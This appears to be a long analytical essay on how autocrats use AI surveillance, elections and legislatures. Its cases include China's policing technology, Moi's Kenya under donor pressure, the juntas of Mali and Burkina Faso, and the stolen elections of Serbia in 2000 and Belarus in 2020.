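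Xu measured arrests using a US congressional commission's database of political prisoners, which has 4,531 usable cases from 2006 to 2017. Police in the average county detained 0.13 people a year, and those in counties with the new cameras detained about 0.1 more. That nearly doubles the rate, but it is only about one extra arrest per county every ten years. A single arrest could still matter if the police choose the person who would have organised a protest. The difference had disappeared by 2017. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most active dissidents, or that dissidents had learned to hide.

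Welfare spending kept growing in counties with the first-phase system, but more slowly than elsewhere. The estimated shortfall was about 31 million yuan per county each year, compared with 29 million yuan of extra security spending. Xu does not think counties were simply moving money from welfare to the police, because the combined shortfall in welfare, farming and education was about 60% larger than the increase in security spending.

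These results describe an earlier period, since the spending data end in 2007, only two years after the first phase finished. Xu also identified the early counties from awards the ministry gave to about 40 police bureaus for their work on the project, and those bureaus may already have been more ambitious than others. This is less of a worry because security spending in their counties had followed much the same path as elsewhere before 2006.

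The evidence on welfare is weaker for the second phase. Xu estimates that counties with the new cameras had 2.4% fewer hospital beds than they would have had without them, but finds no measurable difference in welfare centres or school enrolment. Xu also counts their smaller grain and cotton harvests as a sign of lower public spending, though many other things affect a harvest.

Xu's findings on welfare and arrests suggest that surveillance can replace one kind of co-optation. Xu did not study legislatures, however, and China's people's congresses kept meeting throughout these years.

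### Surveillance alongside violence

Xu expected surveillance to reduce the need for open violence, because police who arrest protest organisers early have fewer crowds to disperse. Rulers would then depend less on soldiers, who might overthrow them.

Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020), in *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, used combined expert ratings to show that when a dictatorship did more to monitor, censor and shut down the internet and social media, torture and political killings usually rose too. They conclude that digital tools supplement older forms of repression rather than replace them, since a government that knows its opponents can choose its victims more precisely. In Egypt, for example, the authorities reportedly arrested at least 33 opposition figures after hacking dissidents' phones.

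In the data, digital repression tends to increase before violence does. This does not prove that one causes the other, because a ruler who expects trouble might start by censoring the internet and turn to torture later.

Frantz and colleagues also found that a large increase in digital repression lowered the chance of any protest in a given year by 4 to 6 percentage points, from an average of 58%. Rulers have good reason to want fewer protests. Between 1946 and 2000, coups ended about a third of the dictatorships that fell, and protests ended 16%. Between 2001 and 2017, coups ended 9% and protests ended 23%.

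It is less clear that digital repression keeps regimes in power. Dictatorships that used more of it were less likely to collapse, but this result depended on the statistical method. When a particular regime increased its digital repression, its risk of collapse hardly changed. Many of the tactics counted as digital repression, such as internet shutdowns, are crude and do not need AI.

### Facial recognition and local unrest

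In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) compared 28,023 contracts between Chinese public security agencies and facial-recognition companies with news reports of protests, demands and threats. Police bought more of the technology in the three months after local unrest.

It is hard to tell whether the purchases worked, because the places with the most unrest also buy the most equipment. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people gather but which the police can't control. They tested whether weather that usually led to unrest had less effect where the police already owned more facial recognition.

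Police AI did reduce the number of incidents. If such weather normally brings eight extra incidents, a typical-sized increase (one standard deviation) in the police's stock of AI would reduce that to six. A similar increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras would reduce it to four. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools.

The result for cameras fits an argument in *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026. It attributes the inconsistent findings on surveillance and protest partly to researchers treating all surveillance as one thing. Visible cameras may only make people more careful about where they gather, whereas a system that identifies people lets the police intervene.

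Police forces that bought more AI may have differed from the others in ways the study could not measure. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI.

They also found that police departments hired fewer officers in the year after buying AI, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks. This is some of the best evidence that AI can reduce the number of people a ruler needs for repression, but it concerns junior police, not generals or ministers.

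Other technology helps the government control the people it still employs. Chinese cities use grid workers, who each watch a group of households and settle disputes. Brown University's Population Studies and Training Center (2026) describes a study of 51,611 procurement contracts, which found that cities also track these workers through their smartphones. Monitoring either the workers or the public could reduce protest.

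Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* that recorded protests in China have nevertheless continued to rise. They note that people with unpaid wages or demolished homes still have a reason to protest when censors delete their posts, and that the party still relies on neighbourhood committees and local officials. They acknowledge that there might have been more protests without surveillance. The rise is therefore compatible with the findings on facial recognition, which compare places with more and less of the technology. Observers may also have become better at finding protests.

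Carrozza and colleagues think AI may help aspiring autocrats more than established ones. China spent decades building a network of informants and officials before adding AI, but a government without such a network can now buy parts of a surveillance system ready-made.

People may also get used to surveillance. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, argue that it makes people follow everyday rules more closely at first, but that the effect fades as they learn the actual risk of breaking them.

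### False alarms and missed threats

Chinese companies are also developing tools that profile individuals and try to predict what they will do, according to Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report* (2026). Predicting behaviour is harder than recognising a face. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that any such system forces a ruler to choose between two kinds of mistake. The police will harass many innocent people if they investigate everyone with even a slightly suspicious score, but will miss some real opponents if they investigate only the highest scores.

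Real opponents are rare, which makes the problem worse. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a system that scans a million people, ten of whom are threats. If it classifies 99% of threats and 99% of innocent people correctly, it will find nearly all ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. The table compares this example with three variations.

| People scanned | Accuracy | Threats found | Innocent people flagged | Share of alerts that are real |
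|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 99% | about 10 | about 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9% | about 10 | about 1,000 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.999% | about 10 | about 10 | 50% |
| 1,000 people on a watch list that includes all ten threats | 99% | about 10 | about 10 | 50% |

The number of false alarms falls as accuracy improves, so Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they write that no amount of computing power can change this arithmetic. In the earlier example, arrests became cheaper than welfare once one arrest in 15 was correct. A system with 99.999% accuracy would easily meet that standard, and so would a much less accurate one that scanned only a good watch list. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works well when the police already have a suspect, as with the blacklisted petitioners.

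Their stronger argument is that such accuracy is hard to reach because people change their behaviour. They leave their phones at home, invent slang or talk in person, so a system trained on last month's behaviour looks for the wrong signs.

Officials can also corrupt the data. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Chinese citizens needed a green code on their phones to travel or enter many public places. In 2022, bank customers in Henan province wanted to protest because they could not withdraw their savings. Local officials reportedly turned their codes red to keep them from travelling. Anyone in Beijing who used the codes to track the disease would have counted these customers as health risks. Officials may also hide unrest or exaggerate threats, depending on whether their superiors want calm or vigilance.

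In November 2022, people in several cities protested against pandemic restrictions by holding up blank sheets of paper. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that a system designed to pick out individuals was poorly suited to a grievance that so many people shared. The government abandoned most restrictions on 7 December, and the police detained some protesters.

### How fear distorts the data

AI systems learn from examples, and people who fear punishment provide few examples of open dissent. In an experiment with Chinese censorship data, Eddie Yang found that AI became less accurate at censorship as repression increased, especially during political crises (*The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, 2025). When people have avoided a subject for years, the system has few examples of it and may fail when they suddenly start discussing it.

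More data from China did not easily solve the problem. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) reports that accuracy improved significantly when Yang added posts by Chinese-language Twitter users, who could write more freely. Posts written freely abroad can therefore help a dictatorship censor its own citizens. But the Hong Kong activist Nathan Law notes in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026) that foreign posts only partly fill the gap, because users inside China have their own coded language.

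Censors can act quickly once they know what to look for. In September 2025, microphones picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and the possibility of living to 150. Chinese platforms soon suppressed discussion of the exchange. One WeChat user reported that a private message he sent a colleague, joking about immortality, never arrived.

Human reviewers still decide many ambiguous cases, and Law considers it unclear whether AI has reduced the overall cost of control. A Taiwanese research institute estimated that China spent 1.33 trillion yuan on public security in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1.19 trillion.

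Yang's experiment concerns censorship, where a human reader can check whether the AI classified a post correctly. Finding future rebels is probably harder, because if a quiet person never rebels, the police cannot know whether that person was loyal, afraid or waiting for others to act first. So the ruler still faces preference falsification, even with far more data.

In Truex's interview *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* (2026), Molly Roberts, who studies Chinese censorship, suggests that AI could let governments rely less on human agents, whose interests may differ from the ruler's. Jennifer Pan, another scholar of Chinese censorship, replies that AI also produces much more text for governments to sort through, so nobody yet knows whether monitoring will become easier.

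### What this leaves for deputies to do

*How Authoritarianism Transforms* (Schlumberger, Edel and colleagues, 2023) cites Seva Gunitsky's argument that social media now gives rulers some of the information they used to get from elections. China's leaders, for instance, often leave posts about local corruption online so they can monitor local officials. Private companies also monitor online opinion for the state, as *How the CCP Outsources Surveillance* (Ong, 2026) describes. This monitoring overlaps with the work of congress deputies.

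Fear probably distorts what people tell a deputy less than what the police can learn about their loyalty, because someone who complains about a broken road wants the government to know about it, while someone planning a protest does not. Surveillance may also find a disloyal business owner, but it cannot give a loyal one the prestige of a seat in congress.

Surveillance can also draw on elections. Several million Venezuelans revealed their opposition to President Hugo Chávez by trying to remove him through a lawful recall vote. In 2004 the government put their names into a simple computer program and distributed it to officials. According to research that Xu cites, the earnings of people listed as opponents fell by 5%, and their employment rate fell by 1.3 percentage points.

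## Kenya and the spread of multiparty elections after the Cold War

The government of Daniel arap Moi, president of Kenya from 1978 to 2002, relied on Western loans and grants, so he could not ignore foreign opinion the way China's leaders largely can when they decide which institutions to keep. In November 1991 the donors withheld some of that money, and within weeks he legalised opposition parties. Kenya is therefore one of the clearest cases of a ruler adopting an institution to satisfy foreign governments.

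### The suspension of aid

Kenya had a parliament throughout Moi's rule, but in 1982 he made his party, the Kenya African National Union (KANU), the only legal one. In July 1991 he was still defending one-party rule and swearing to crush his opponents like rats, according to The Star's *How the West used aid to shape Kenya politics* (2022).

Western governments supported Kenya generously during the Cold War. After it ended, they threatened for more than a year to link aid to democracy before meeting in Paris on 25 and 26 November 1991 (The Christian Science Monitor, *Major Aid Donors Target Kenya For Violations of Human Rights*). They suspended $350 million in new aid until Kenya curbed corruption and opened up its politics (Brown 2001, *Authoritarian leaders and multiparty elections in Africa*). In December the Kenyan parliament repealed the constitutional clause banning parties other than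 the ruling one.

The suspension was only partial. A British minister told Parliament in January 1993 that Britain had not suspended its own aid programme, worth £29 million in 1991–92 (Hansard (1993)). It had withheld only new balance-of-payments support, which helps a government pay for imports and foreign debts.

### Donors or protesters?

Many Kenyans had been demanding the same change, and deadly riots had broken out over it in July 1990. Peter Anyang' Nyong'o helped organise the Forum for the Restoration of Democracy (FORD), the main opposition movement. He told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that the donors would not have cut off new aid without pressure from inside Kenya.

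Domestic pressure had already won smaller concessions. According to Human Rights Watch reporting from the time, the government announced at the start of 1991 that it would end queue voting, in which people lined up in public behind their candidate. But Moi kept the ban on other parties through more than a year of protest and dropped it immediately after the Paris meeting. Donor pressure probably explains the timing, and the protests help explain why donors singled out Kenya.

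Events in 1997 suggest that the amount of money at stake did not determine how much Moi conceded. Large crowds were demanding constitutional reform, police killed dozens of people, and donors froze more than $400 million, but Moi conceded much less than he had in 1991. Brown thinks Moi knew by then that he could hold an unfair election and donors would raise only token objections.

### Winning with 37% of the vote

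The opposition split soon after it became legal. FORD broke into two parties, led by Kenneth Matiba and Oginga Odinga, because neither man would let the other run for president. Mwai Kibaki, a former vice-president, left Moi's government in December 1991 and founded a third party. In December 1992 Moi won the presidency with 37% of the vote against seven opponents. KANU won 100 of the 188 elected seats in parliament with 30% of the vote, partly because its strongholds had smaller constituencies.

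Moi had also changed the rules in his favour. From August 1992, a winning candidate needed at least 25% of the vote in five of the eight provinces, and only Moi had support in that many. KANU spent an estimated $60 million buying votes. Militias attacked ethnic groups associated with the opposition, killing more than 1,500 people and driving about 300,000 from their homes. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 1993* (1993) blames the government for fuelling this violence.

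Most commentators thought a united opposition would have won, but Brown doubts it, because many of Odinga's supporters would have preferred Moi to a president from a rival ethnic group, as would many of Matiba's. Brown counts only about ten constituencies where opposition parties clearly split the vote and let KANU in. KANU had 112 of the 200 seats in parliament, including 12 members appointed by Moi, so without those ten it would still have had a majority, with 102. Fraud mattered more, since a detailed study that Brown cites found that KANU would have won 15 to 20 fewer seats if the votes had been counted honestly, leaving it with at most 97, short of a majority.

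The donors did little about any of this. They had spent about $2.1 million on the election, wanted it to go ahead, and helped talk the opposition out of three boycotts. They disliked Moi but feared disorder more. About a year after the vote they pledged $850 million in new aid, and in December 1994 another $800 million (Borst (1994)). After the 1997 election, the donors' own observers calculated that the opposition should have won a narrow majority in parliament, but the donors deleted this finding from the published report.

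Moi had found that he could satisfy the donors with an election he was almost certain to win. But the 1992 reforms also limited presidents to two terms, which kept him from running in 2002. Kibaki won that year at the head of a united opposition, and KANU gave up power.

### Multiparty elections spread

One-party and military rule had been common in Africa before 1989, and leaders such as Julius Nyerere of Tanzania defended the one-party state on principle. In the 1990s most of the continent's authoritarian governments held multiparty elections. Levitsky and Way (2010), in *Competitive Authoritarianism*, counted 33 countries in 1995 where elections were unfair but the opposition had a real chance of winning. These countries outnumbered the full democracies in the developing and post-communist world.

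The number of autocracies fell from 73 in 1991 to 57 in 2012, according to an essay for Good Authority by the political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz. But there were still 32 competitive authoritarian regimes in 2019, according to Levitsky and Way's *The New Competitive Authoritarianism* (2020). Many were not in the countries that had such regimes in the early 1990s. Of 35 that did, 15 were democracies by 2019, 15 were still (or again) competitive authoritarian, and five had become full autocracies.

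### Dependence on the West and ties to it

Levitsky and Way use two factors to explain why foreign pressure worked better in some countries than in others. The first, leverage, is a country's dependence on the West. It is low for states with nuclear weapons, oil or a huge domestic market, and for those that can get help elsewhere. Kuwait's emir, for example, could close his assembly without worrying about aid. The second, linkage, is the density of a country's ties to the West, such as trade, travel, education and news coverage.

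Donors with leverage can punish a ruler, but they may settle for very little, as they did in Kenya. Where a country has dense ties to the West, or linkage, Western governments are more likely to hear about abuses. Local politicians, officials and business people also have more to lose if relations with the West deteriorate, so some of them turn against the ruler. This happened in the Dominican Republic after a stolen election in 1994. Levitsky and Way conclude in *International Linkage and Democratization* that leverage was rarely enough to democratise a country by itself and that linkage contributed more consistently.

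Levitsky and Way's evidence is strongest for the Americas and East-Central Europe, the regions with the densest ties to the West. Nearly every competitive authoritarian regime there in the early 1990s had democratised by 2004. But six of the 32 regimes on the 2019 list were in these regions, including Hungary and Honduras. These countries still had ties to the West, but Levitsky and Way think Western governments had lost interest in punishing abuses, so business leaders and officials no longer feared the consequences of tolerating them. If so, these ties promote democracy only when Western governments are willing to act.

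### Why a cheat would invite observers

Foreign election observers became common in the same period. Susan Hyde, a political scientist, argues that the first governments to invite them were mostly honest ones that wanted to prove it. Donors rewarded these governments, and others copied them. Eventually almost every honest government invited observers, so donors could assume that any government that refused had something to hide. This gave even rulers who intended to cheat a reason to let observers in.

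Suppose aid is worth 10 to a ruler who plans to cheat, and observers have a 60% chance of catching him. If they catch him, he gets no aid and suffers embarrassment worth −3. Inviting them is therefore worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 3 = 2.2. As long as few governments invite observers, he can refuse and still receive the aid, so he refuses. Once donors treat refusal as evidence that he plans to cheat, refusing is worth 0, and he invites observers even though they will probably catch him.

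A ruler can improve his chances of a favourable report by choosing the observers. Kenya's government admitted a Commonwealth team in 1992 but refused to accredit two American organisations, the Carter Center and the National Democratic Institute, which were among the more critical groups. The Commonwealth observers doubted the government's commitment to democracy but still called the election a "giant step on the road to multi-party democracy".

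Hyde's argument also depends on how much donors offer. If the aid in the example were worth only 3, inviting observers would be worth −0.6, so the ruler would not invite them.

### Rulers who had lost a patron

Boix and Svolik offer a different explanation, which doesn't depend on foreign demands for elections. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union gave many dictators money and weapons. In their model, this aid added to the ruler's own power, λ, and let him govern with fewer domestic allies. When the superpowers withdrew their support, rulers needed more allies at home, and a legislature made it easier to share power with them.

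They tested this on dictatorships between 1950 and 1999. The table shows their estimates of the chance that a dictatorship without an elected legislature would create one in a given year. The last two columns convert these estimates into the chance within ten years, assuming the yearly chance stays the same.

| Economy | Yearly chance, Cold War | Yearly chance, afterwards | Within ten years, Cold War | Within ten years, afterwards |
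|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exports a single product | 3.6% | 6.9% | 31% | 51% |
| Highly diversified exports | 17% | 26% | 84% | 95% |

Boix and Svolik expected this difference between the two kinds of economy, because a ruler who controls a country's only export can pay subordinates to do what allies would otherwise do. But they found no significant link between legislatures and exports of oil, the obvious example of such a product.

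The main weakness is how they measured foreign support. They had no figures for the aid or weapons each ruler received, only a variable for whether the year was before or after 1990. The estimates would look the same whether legislatures spread because donors demanded them, because communism had lost its appeal, or because dictators were copying their neighbours. The estimates also do not cover what happened in Kenya, which already had a parliament and was legalising rival parties.

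### How to tell the two explanations apart

The two explanations make different predictions about some changes in foreign policy:

| What foreign governments do | If rulers hold elections to please donors | If rulers share power because they need allies |
|---|---|---|
| Keep paying but stop asking for elections | Fewer elections | Little change |
| Stop paying and stop asking | Fewer elections | More power-sharing |
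| A new patron pays and asks for nothing | Fewer elections | Less power-sharing |

A researcher would need to know how much support each ruler lost and whether the donors had attached conditions to it. Countries that lost Soviet aid but faced little Western pressure would be especially useful cases. If their rulers created legislatures as often as other rulers did, that would favour Boix and Svolik. The researcher would also need to know who got the seats, since an institution for sharing power should be full of people the ruler needs.

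Moi's reforms fit the first explanation better. The donors made a specific demand, he met part of it, and they restored most of the money. Legalising parties also made it easier for an ally to desert him, as Kibaki did. This doesn't rule out Boix and Svolik's account for other countries, and both explanations could be true of a ruler who lost a patron and then had to borrow from Western governments.

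### Less pressure from Washington

In a cable on 17 July 2025, the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, told American diplomats not to comment on the fairness or integrity of foreign elections. Reuters' *Trump administration tells US diplomats abroad not to opine on foreign elections* (2025) reported an exception for cases with a "clear and compelling" foreign policy interest. According to the Associated Press, which saw the cable, any comment should be brief and focus on congratulating the winner.

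The US government had also cut programmes that paid for independent election monitoring (Johnson 2025, *Trump turns away from supporting fair elections abroad*) and dismantled its aid agency, USAID. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Diplomacy Without Consequences* suggests that people may come to see Rubio's order as the Trump administration's most momentous act in Africa.

These changes come close to the case in the second row of the table, but they are an imperfect test. Much American aid paid for medicine and food, so losing it may not make a ruler more dependent on his generals or party chiefs. The order is also less than a year and a half old, and many countries have not held a national election since.

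Western pressure had been weakening for much longer, though, and the earlier decline did not lead many rulers to abolish elections. In Cambodia, Hun Sen banned the main opposition party once he had China's support and less to fear from the West, but Levitsky and Way found few other cases like this by 2019. They argue that multiparty elections were still the most widely accepted way to gain power, and that many citizens valued being able to vote out a bad government. Many autocrats were also too weak to abolish elections. Their police were badly paid and their parties barely existed, so they could not be sure of suppressing any protests that followed.

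Many African rulers still hold elections. Ethiopia voted in June 2026, and observers widely expected Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed to win. DW's *Democracy in Africa* (2026) reports that the vote excluded the whole Tigray region, where a civil war ended in 2022. Even officers who took power by force have run for election. Mahamat Déby won in Chad in 2024, and Brice Oligui Nguema won in Gabon in 2025.

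### Mali and Burkina Faso abolish parties

The military rulers of Mali and Burkina Faso have done the opposite. Levitsky and Way counted both countries among the competitive authoritarian regimes in 2019 and cited Mali as a state too weak to consolidate a dictatorship.

Assimi Goïta led coups in Mali in 2020 and 2021. His government put off elections promised for February 2022 and then for February 2024. In May 2025, after several hundred people demonstrated for multiparty elections, it dissolved every political party and forbade their members to meet. Kapoor's *Mali's military government dissolves all political parties* (2025) reports that the transitional legislature had voted for the dissolution the day before. By September 2026 Goïta had been in power for nearly six years without an election, according to allAfrica's *Mali* (2026).

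Captain Ibrahim Traoré took power in Burkina Faso in September 2022 and at first promised an election in 2024, but he later extended his rule by five years. On 29 January 2026 his cabinet approved a decree dissolving all parties (Human Rights Watch, *Burkina Faso's Junta Pulls the Plug on Political Life*, 2026), including parties that had supported his coup (The African Mirror, *Burkina Faso has dissolved all political parties*). In April he told journalists that "people need to forget about democracy" (Crowe, *Forget democracy, Burkina Faso military leader Traore says*, 2026).

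Rubio's order cannot have caused this, because Mali had postponed its elections years earlier and dissolved its parties two months before he sent the cable. The more likely cause is that both governments had already reduced their dependence on the West and its African partners. They turned to Russia for military help, and in January 2025 they left ECOWAS, the West African bloc that had been pressing them to hold elections. But Russian support puts them in the third row of the table, where both explanations predict fewer institutions, so we cannot use these cases to determine which explanation is right.

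The governments blame the war against jihadist groups, which control parts of both countries. In August 2026 Burkina Faso's foreign minister told a UN envoy that if the region's rulers had wanted power for themselves, they could have held quick elections and stayed in office legally (Amoussou (2026), in *Face à l'envoyée de l'ONU, le Burkina Faso défend la position*). The argument is self-serving, but Déby and Oligui Nguema did roughly what he describes. The war makes voting difficult in some areas, but it does not explain why the governments abolished parties, since they could have postponed elections without doing so.

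Burkina Faso still faces some outside pressure, though the African Union and the European Parliament have little to offer a government that no longer wants their approval. In July 2026 the chairman of the African Union's commission called for elections after the transition (Amoussou (2026), in *Burkina Faso*). The European Parliament voted 476 to 11 to condemn the government's repression (European Parliament's *Resolution on the continued crackdown on civic space and fundamental freedoms* (2026)).

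Traoré abolished the parties but kept a legislature. When its 71 members took office in November 2022, he had appointed 20 and the security forces 16, which together made a majority. Regions had chosen 13, civil society groups 12 and political parties 10, according to Africanews (2022). Such an assembly could serve the purpose Boix and Svolik describe, because it gives seats to the officers whose support Traoré needs. But it shows little sign of restraining him. In February 2026, all 69 members who voted on the bill to dissolve the parties approved it (APA News' *Burkina political parties dissolved* (2026)).

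The legislature still has a use abroad. Two months after that vote, now called the Legislative Assembly of the People, it took part in a meeting of the world's parliaments in Istanbul, where one of its vice-presidents spoke (Diallo, 2026, in *Participation du Burkina Faso à la 152e Assemblée générale de l'Union interparlementaire*).

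## Serbia 2000 and Belarus 2020: stolen elections and mass protest

The rulers of Mali and Burkina Faso avoid the risk of losing an election by not holding one. Slobodan Milošević, who had dominated Serbia since the late 1980s, called an election in 2000 months before he had to, tried to falsify the result, and lost power within two weeks. Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus claimed a far less believable victory in 2020 and stayed in power, despite the largest protests in his country's history.

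### Why fraud brings people onto the streets

People in a corrupt dictatorship usually face its abuses alone. A driver who refuses to bribe a policeman may go to jail, and the police will go on taking bribes from everyone else. Tucker (2007), in *Enough! Electoral Fraud, Collective Action Problems, and Post-Communist Colored Revolutions*, argues that major electoral fraud makes protest more attractive when people believe it changed who won. The fraud wrongs the whole country on the same day, so each person can expect others to be angry too. Each protester's risk of punishment falls as the crowd grows. If the protest succeeds, the ruler leaves office straight away.

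Suppose the police can arrest 1,000 people a day, and someone angry about the fraud thinks being arrested is 50 times as bad as taking part in a protest is good. This person will join only if the chance of arrest is below 1 in 50. In a crowd of 2,000 the chance is 1 in 2, so they stay at home. In a crowd of 200,000 it is only 1 in 200, so they join. They need to expect a crowd of more than 50,000, which nobody expects on an ordinary day.

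The deadline also helps protesters, because people who want to stop the ruler must act before the new term begins. Foreign journalists are watching, and an opposition that has united behind one candidate can tell people where to gather. But Tucker admits that fraud cannot fully explain why anyone would be the 100,001st protester, since one more person hardly affects the outcome. In the example, people join because they value taking part.

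Fearon (2006), in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, asks why citizens need elections if they can threaten a ruler with revolt. In his model, a ruler divides public money among the citizens and falls if enough of them protest. If each citizen sees only their own share, those the ruler cheats cannot tell how many others he has cheated. If small protests also go unnoticed, no revolt starts, and the ruler can keep all the money.

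Regular elections solve this problem. People learn from the result how many others are dissatisfied, and they know from the calendar when to act. If the ruler cancels the vote, rigs it blatantly or refuses to leave after losing, everyone finds out at about the same time. Cancelling an expected election can therefore be as dangerous for the ruler as stealing one.

The published version of the paper, Fearon (2011), considers two ways this can fail. A faction that controls the army may prefer to fight after losing. Subtle fraud may also leave citizens unsure whether the ruler has cheated enough to justify a revolt, unless an independent organisation can tell them how widespread discontent is.

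### An election Milošević did not have to call

Milošević's government controlled state television and sometimes had its critics killed, but opposition parties sat in parliament and ran several cities. Timothy Garton Ash, who reported from Belgrade for Hoover Digest, calls the system a "demokratura", a mixture of democracy and dictatorship. When the government falsified local election results in 1996, three months of protests forced Milošević to give the opposition the town halls it had won, but he kept the presidency.

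Slobodan Milošević's term as president of Yugoslavia, which by then consisted of Serbia and Montenegro, ran until July 2001. In July 2000 he changed the constitution so that voters would elect the president directly. On 27 July he called the election for 24 September, according to the International Crisis Group's *Yugoslavia's Presidential Election*.

Milošević was counting on a divided opposition, but 18 parties formed an alliance. The alliance used opinion polls to choose its candidate (Cevallos 2001, *Whither the Bulldozer?*). Voters distrusted the two best-known opposition leaders, so it picked Vojislav Koštunica, a nationalist with a small party and no reputation for corruption. Otpor ("Resistance"), a student movement that had grown to more than 70,000 activists, urged young people to vote. A sympathiser inside the government had warned Otpor that an election was coming, and the movement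 had already printed about sixty tons of campaign material.

The alliance also prepared to count the votes itself. It worked with an independent monitoring group to train at least 15,000 volunteers, and Tucker puts the number of opposition monitors at 25,000. With 97.5% of ballots counted, the alliance announced that Koštunica had 55% of the vote and Milošević 35%.

On 26 September the official election commission gave Koštunica 48.2%. Both counts put him first, and the dispute was over whether he had passed the 50% needed to avoid a second round. Garton Ash puts Koštunica's true share only just above 50%. If that is right, the opposition's figure was too high and the government needed to change relatively few votes. Koštunica refused to take part in a second round, although many Western politicians advised him to.

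### From the coal mines to parliament

The opposition called a general strike. It began patchily but took hold at the Kolubara mines, whose coal generated more than half of Serbia's electricity. The Christian Science Monitor's *Milosevic digs in as strikes build* reported 4,000 strikers there, and IWPR, a news organisation that covers conflicts, later reported 7,000. Miners had long supported Milošević, but their wages had roughly halved since the Kosovo war of 1999. When the commander of the army offered to double their pay, they said they wanted only recognition of the election result.

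Police moved into the mines on the night of 3 October, and the strike leaders appealed for help. IWPR reported that as many as 300 lorries, buses and cars brought supporters to one of the mines, where about 800 police officers retreated. At one point three old men on a tractor drove slowly towards a line of police, and the line opened. Crawshaw reported in *The fearless strikers who finally turned the tide* (2000) that the confrontation ended without a shot.

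On 4 October the Constitutional Court annulled the election. The next day, convoys from provincial towns pushed through police roadblocks to Belgrade. One convoy brought a bulldozer and about 1,000 armed veterans of the police and army. More than half a million people gathered in the city. The police fired tear gas but gave up after the crowd stormed parliament and the state television building. Milošević conceded on television the following evening.

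### Why the police stood aside

According to Cevallos, opposition leaders had spent many hours with senior police and army officers, trying to get them to promise not to use force against peaceful rallies. Otpor had sent soldiers flowers on Army Day. *Power and persuasion* (Binnendijk and Marovic, 2006), one of whose authors belonged to Otpor, describes these efforts as part of a deliberate plan to make officers less willing to attack and to make the consequences worse if they did.

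DW reports that generals and police officers refused an order to shoot into the crowd and attack it from the air. Kurtz (2018) writes that protest leaders were in touch with the special police, most of whom refused to attack. Garton Ash thinks that disaffected veterans of the secret police and special forces may have kept Milošević misinformed and his forces inactive, hoping to protect their own money and freedom, but he calls this informed speculation. After the revolution, officers who had only hesitated also had good reason to say that they had refused.

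Thompson and Kuntz (2004) point out in *Stolen Elections* that a stolen election tests the loyalty of a regime's staff. Police officers who might have believed that the protesters were a noisy minority now had evidence that most voters agreed with the protesters.

### Did the method spread, or were the regimes weak?

In November 2003, Georgians protested against a fraudulent parliamentary election until a crowd forced its way into the new parliament and President Eduard Shevardnadze resigned. A year later, Ukraine's election commission declared that Viktor Yanukovych had won the presidency by 49.5% to 46.6%, although exit polls showed his opponent, Viktor Yushchenko, ahead by 52% to 43%. Protesters camped in central Kyiv for weeks, the Supreme Court ordered a new vote, and Yushchenko won it.

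Activists from both countries had trained in Serbia, and some demonstrators in Georgia carried a sign with Otpor's slogan, "He's finished", in Serbian. Mark Beissinger, whose work Tucker summarises, argues that opposition leaders learned from earlier revolutions. Tucker adds that ordinary people did too, since the success in Serbia gave Georgians a reason to expect the same.

Lucan Way argues instead that Ukraine's president, Leonid Kuchma, failed because he had never consolidated an authoritarian regime. According to a summary on civilresistance.info, Henry Hale sees the revolutions of 2003–2005 as struggles inside the regime over who would succeed the president. That explanation fits Ukraine, where Kuchma was leaving office and officials had to decide whom to serve next, but it would not fit Serbia, where Milošević meant to stay.

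The spread of the method probably explains why people attempted these revolutions better than why they succeeded. Belarusians who protested after the March 2006 election had four successes to imitate, including Kyrgyzstan's the year before, but they failed. Tucker claims to explain only why people protest, not whether they succeed.

The example may also lose its influence if the new leaders disappoint. Within half a year of Ukraine's revolution, a newspaper that had supported it was asking how Yushchenko's government was any more honest than Kuchma's. Gehlbach and colleagues describe a model in which people who see several revolutions fail to improve government conclude that a good government is too unlikely to be worth protesting for.

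### Belarus, August 2020

Lukashenko had been president since 1994. Before the election of 9 August 2020, the authorities jailed two of his likely opponents, and a third fled abroad. The authorities allowed Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya, the wife of one of the jailed men, to run, and the other opposition campaigns united behind her. The election commission announced that Lukashenko had won by 80.1% to 10.1%.

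The authorities had kept most independent observers out, so activists asked voters to photograph their ballots and send them to an online platform called Golos ("Voice"). More than a million people registered with it. The activists also collected official results sheets from about 1,300 of the country's 5,767 polling stations. On those sheets alone, Tsikhanouskaya had about 470,000 votes, four-fifths of the commission's nationwide total for her. This is strong evidence of fraud, but it does not establish her true share of the vote, because officials may have been more willing to publish honest results where she did well.

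Landslides had helped Mexico's ruling party look unbeatable, but few people believed Lukashenko's. Police used stun grenades and rubber bullets on the first nights. Within days they had detained nearly 7,000 people, and they beat many of them in custody. The violence brought out more protesters. On 16 August perhaps 200,000 people gathered in Minsk, and huge crowds returned on Sundays for weeks. Workers at state factories went on strike, and some heckled Lukashenko when he came to speak to them.

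Some police officers resigned and posted videos of themselves throwing away their uniforms, but no unit changed sides. Tsikhanouskaya left for Lithuania under pressure from the authorities. On 27 August Vladimir Putin said he had formed a reserve of Russian police to send to Belarus if necessary, and in September he promised a loan of $1.5 billion. The strikes faded as managers dismissed strikers and police arrested their leaders. By the end of the year the police had made more than 30,000 detentions and the large marches had stopped.

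| | Serbia, 2000 | Belarus, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Official result | Challenger ahead with 48.2%, second round needed | Ruler wins with 80.1% |
| Independent evidence | Opposition count giving the challenger 55% | Ballot photographs and about 1,300 results sheets |
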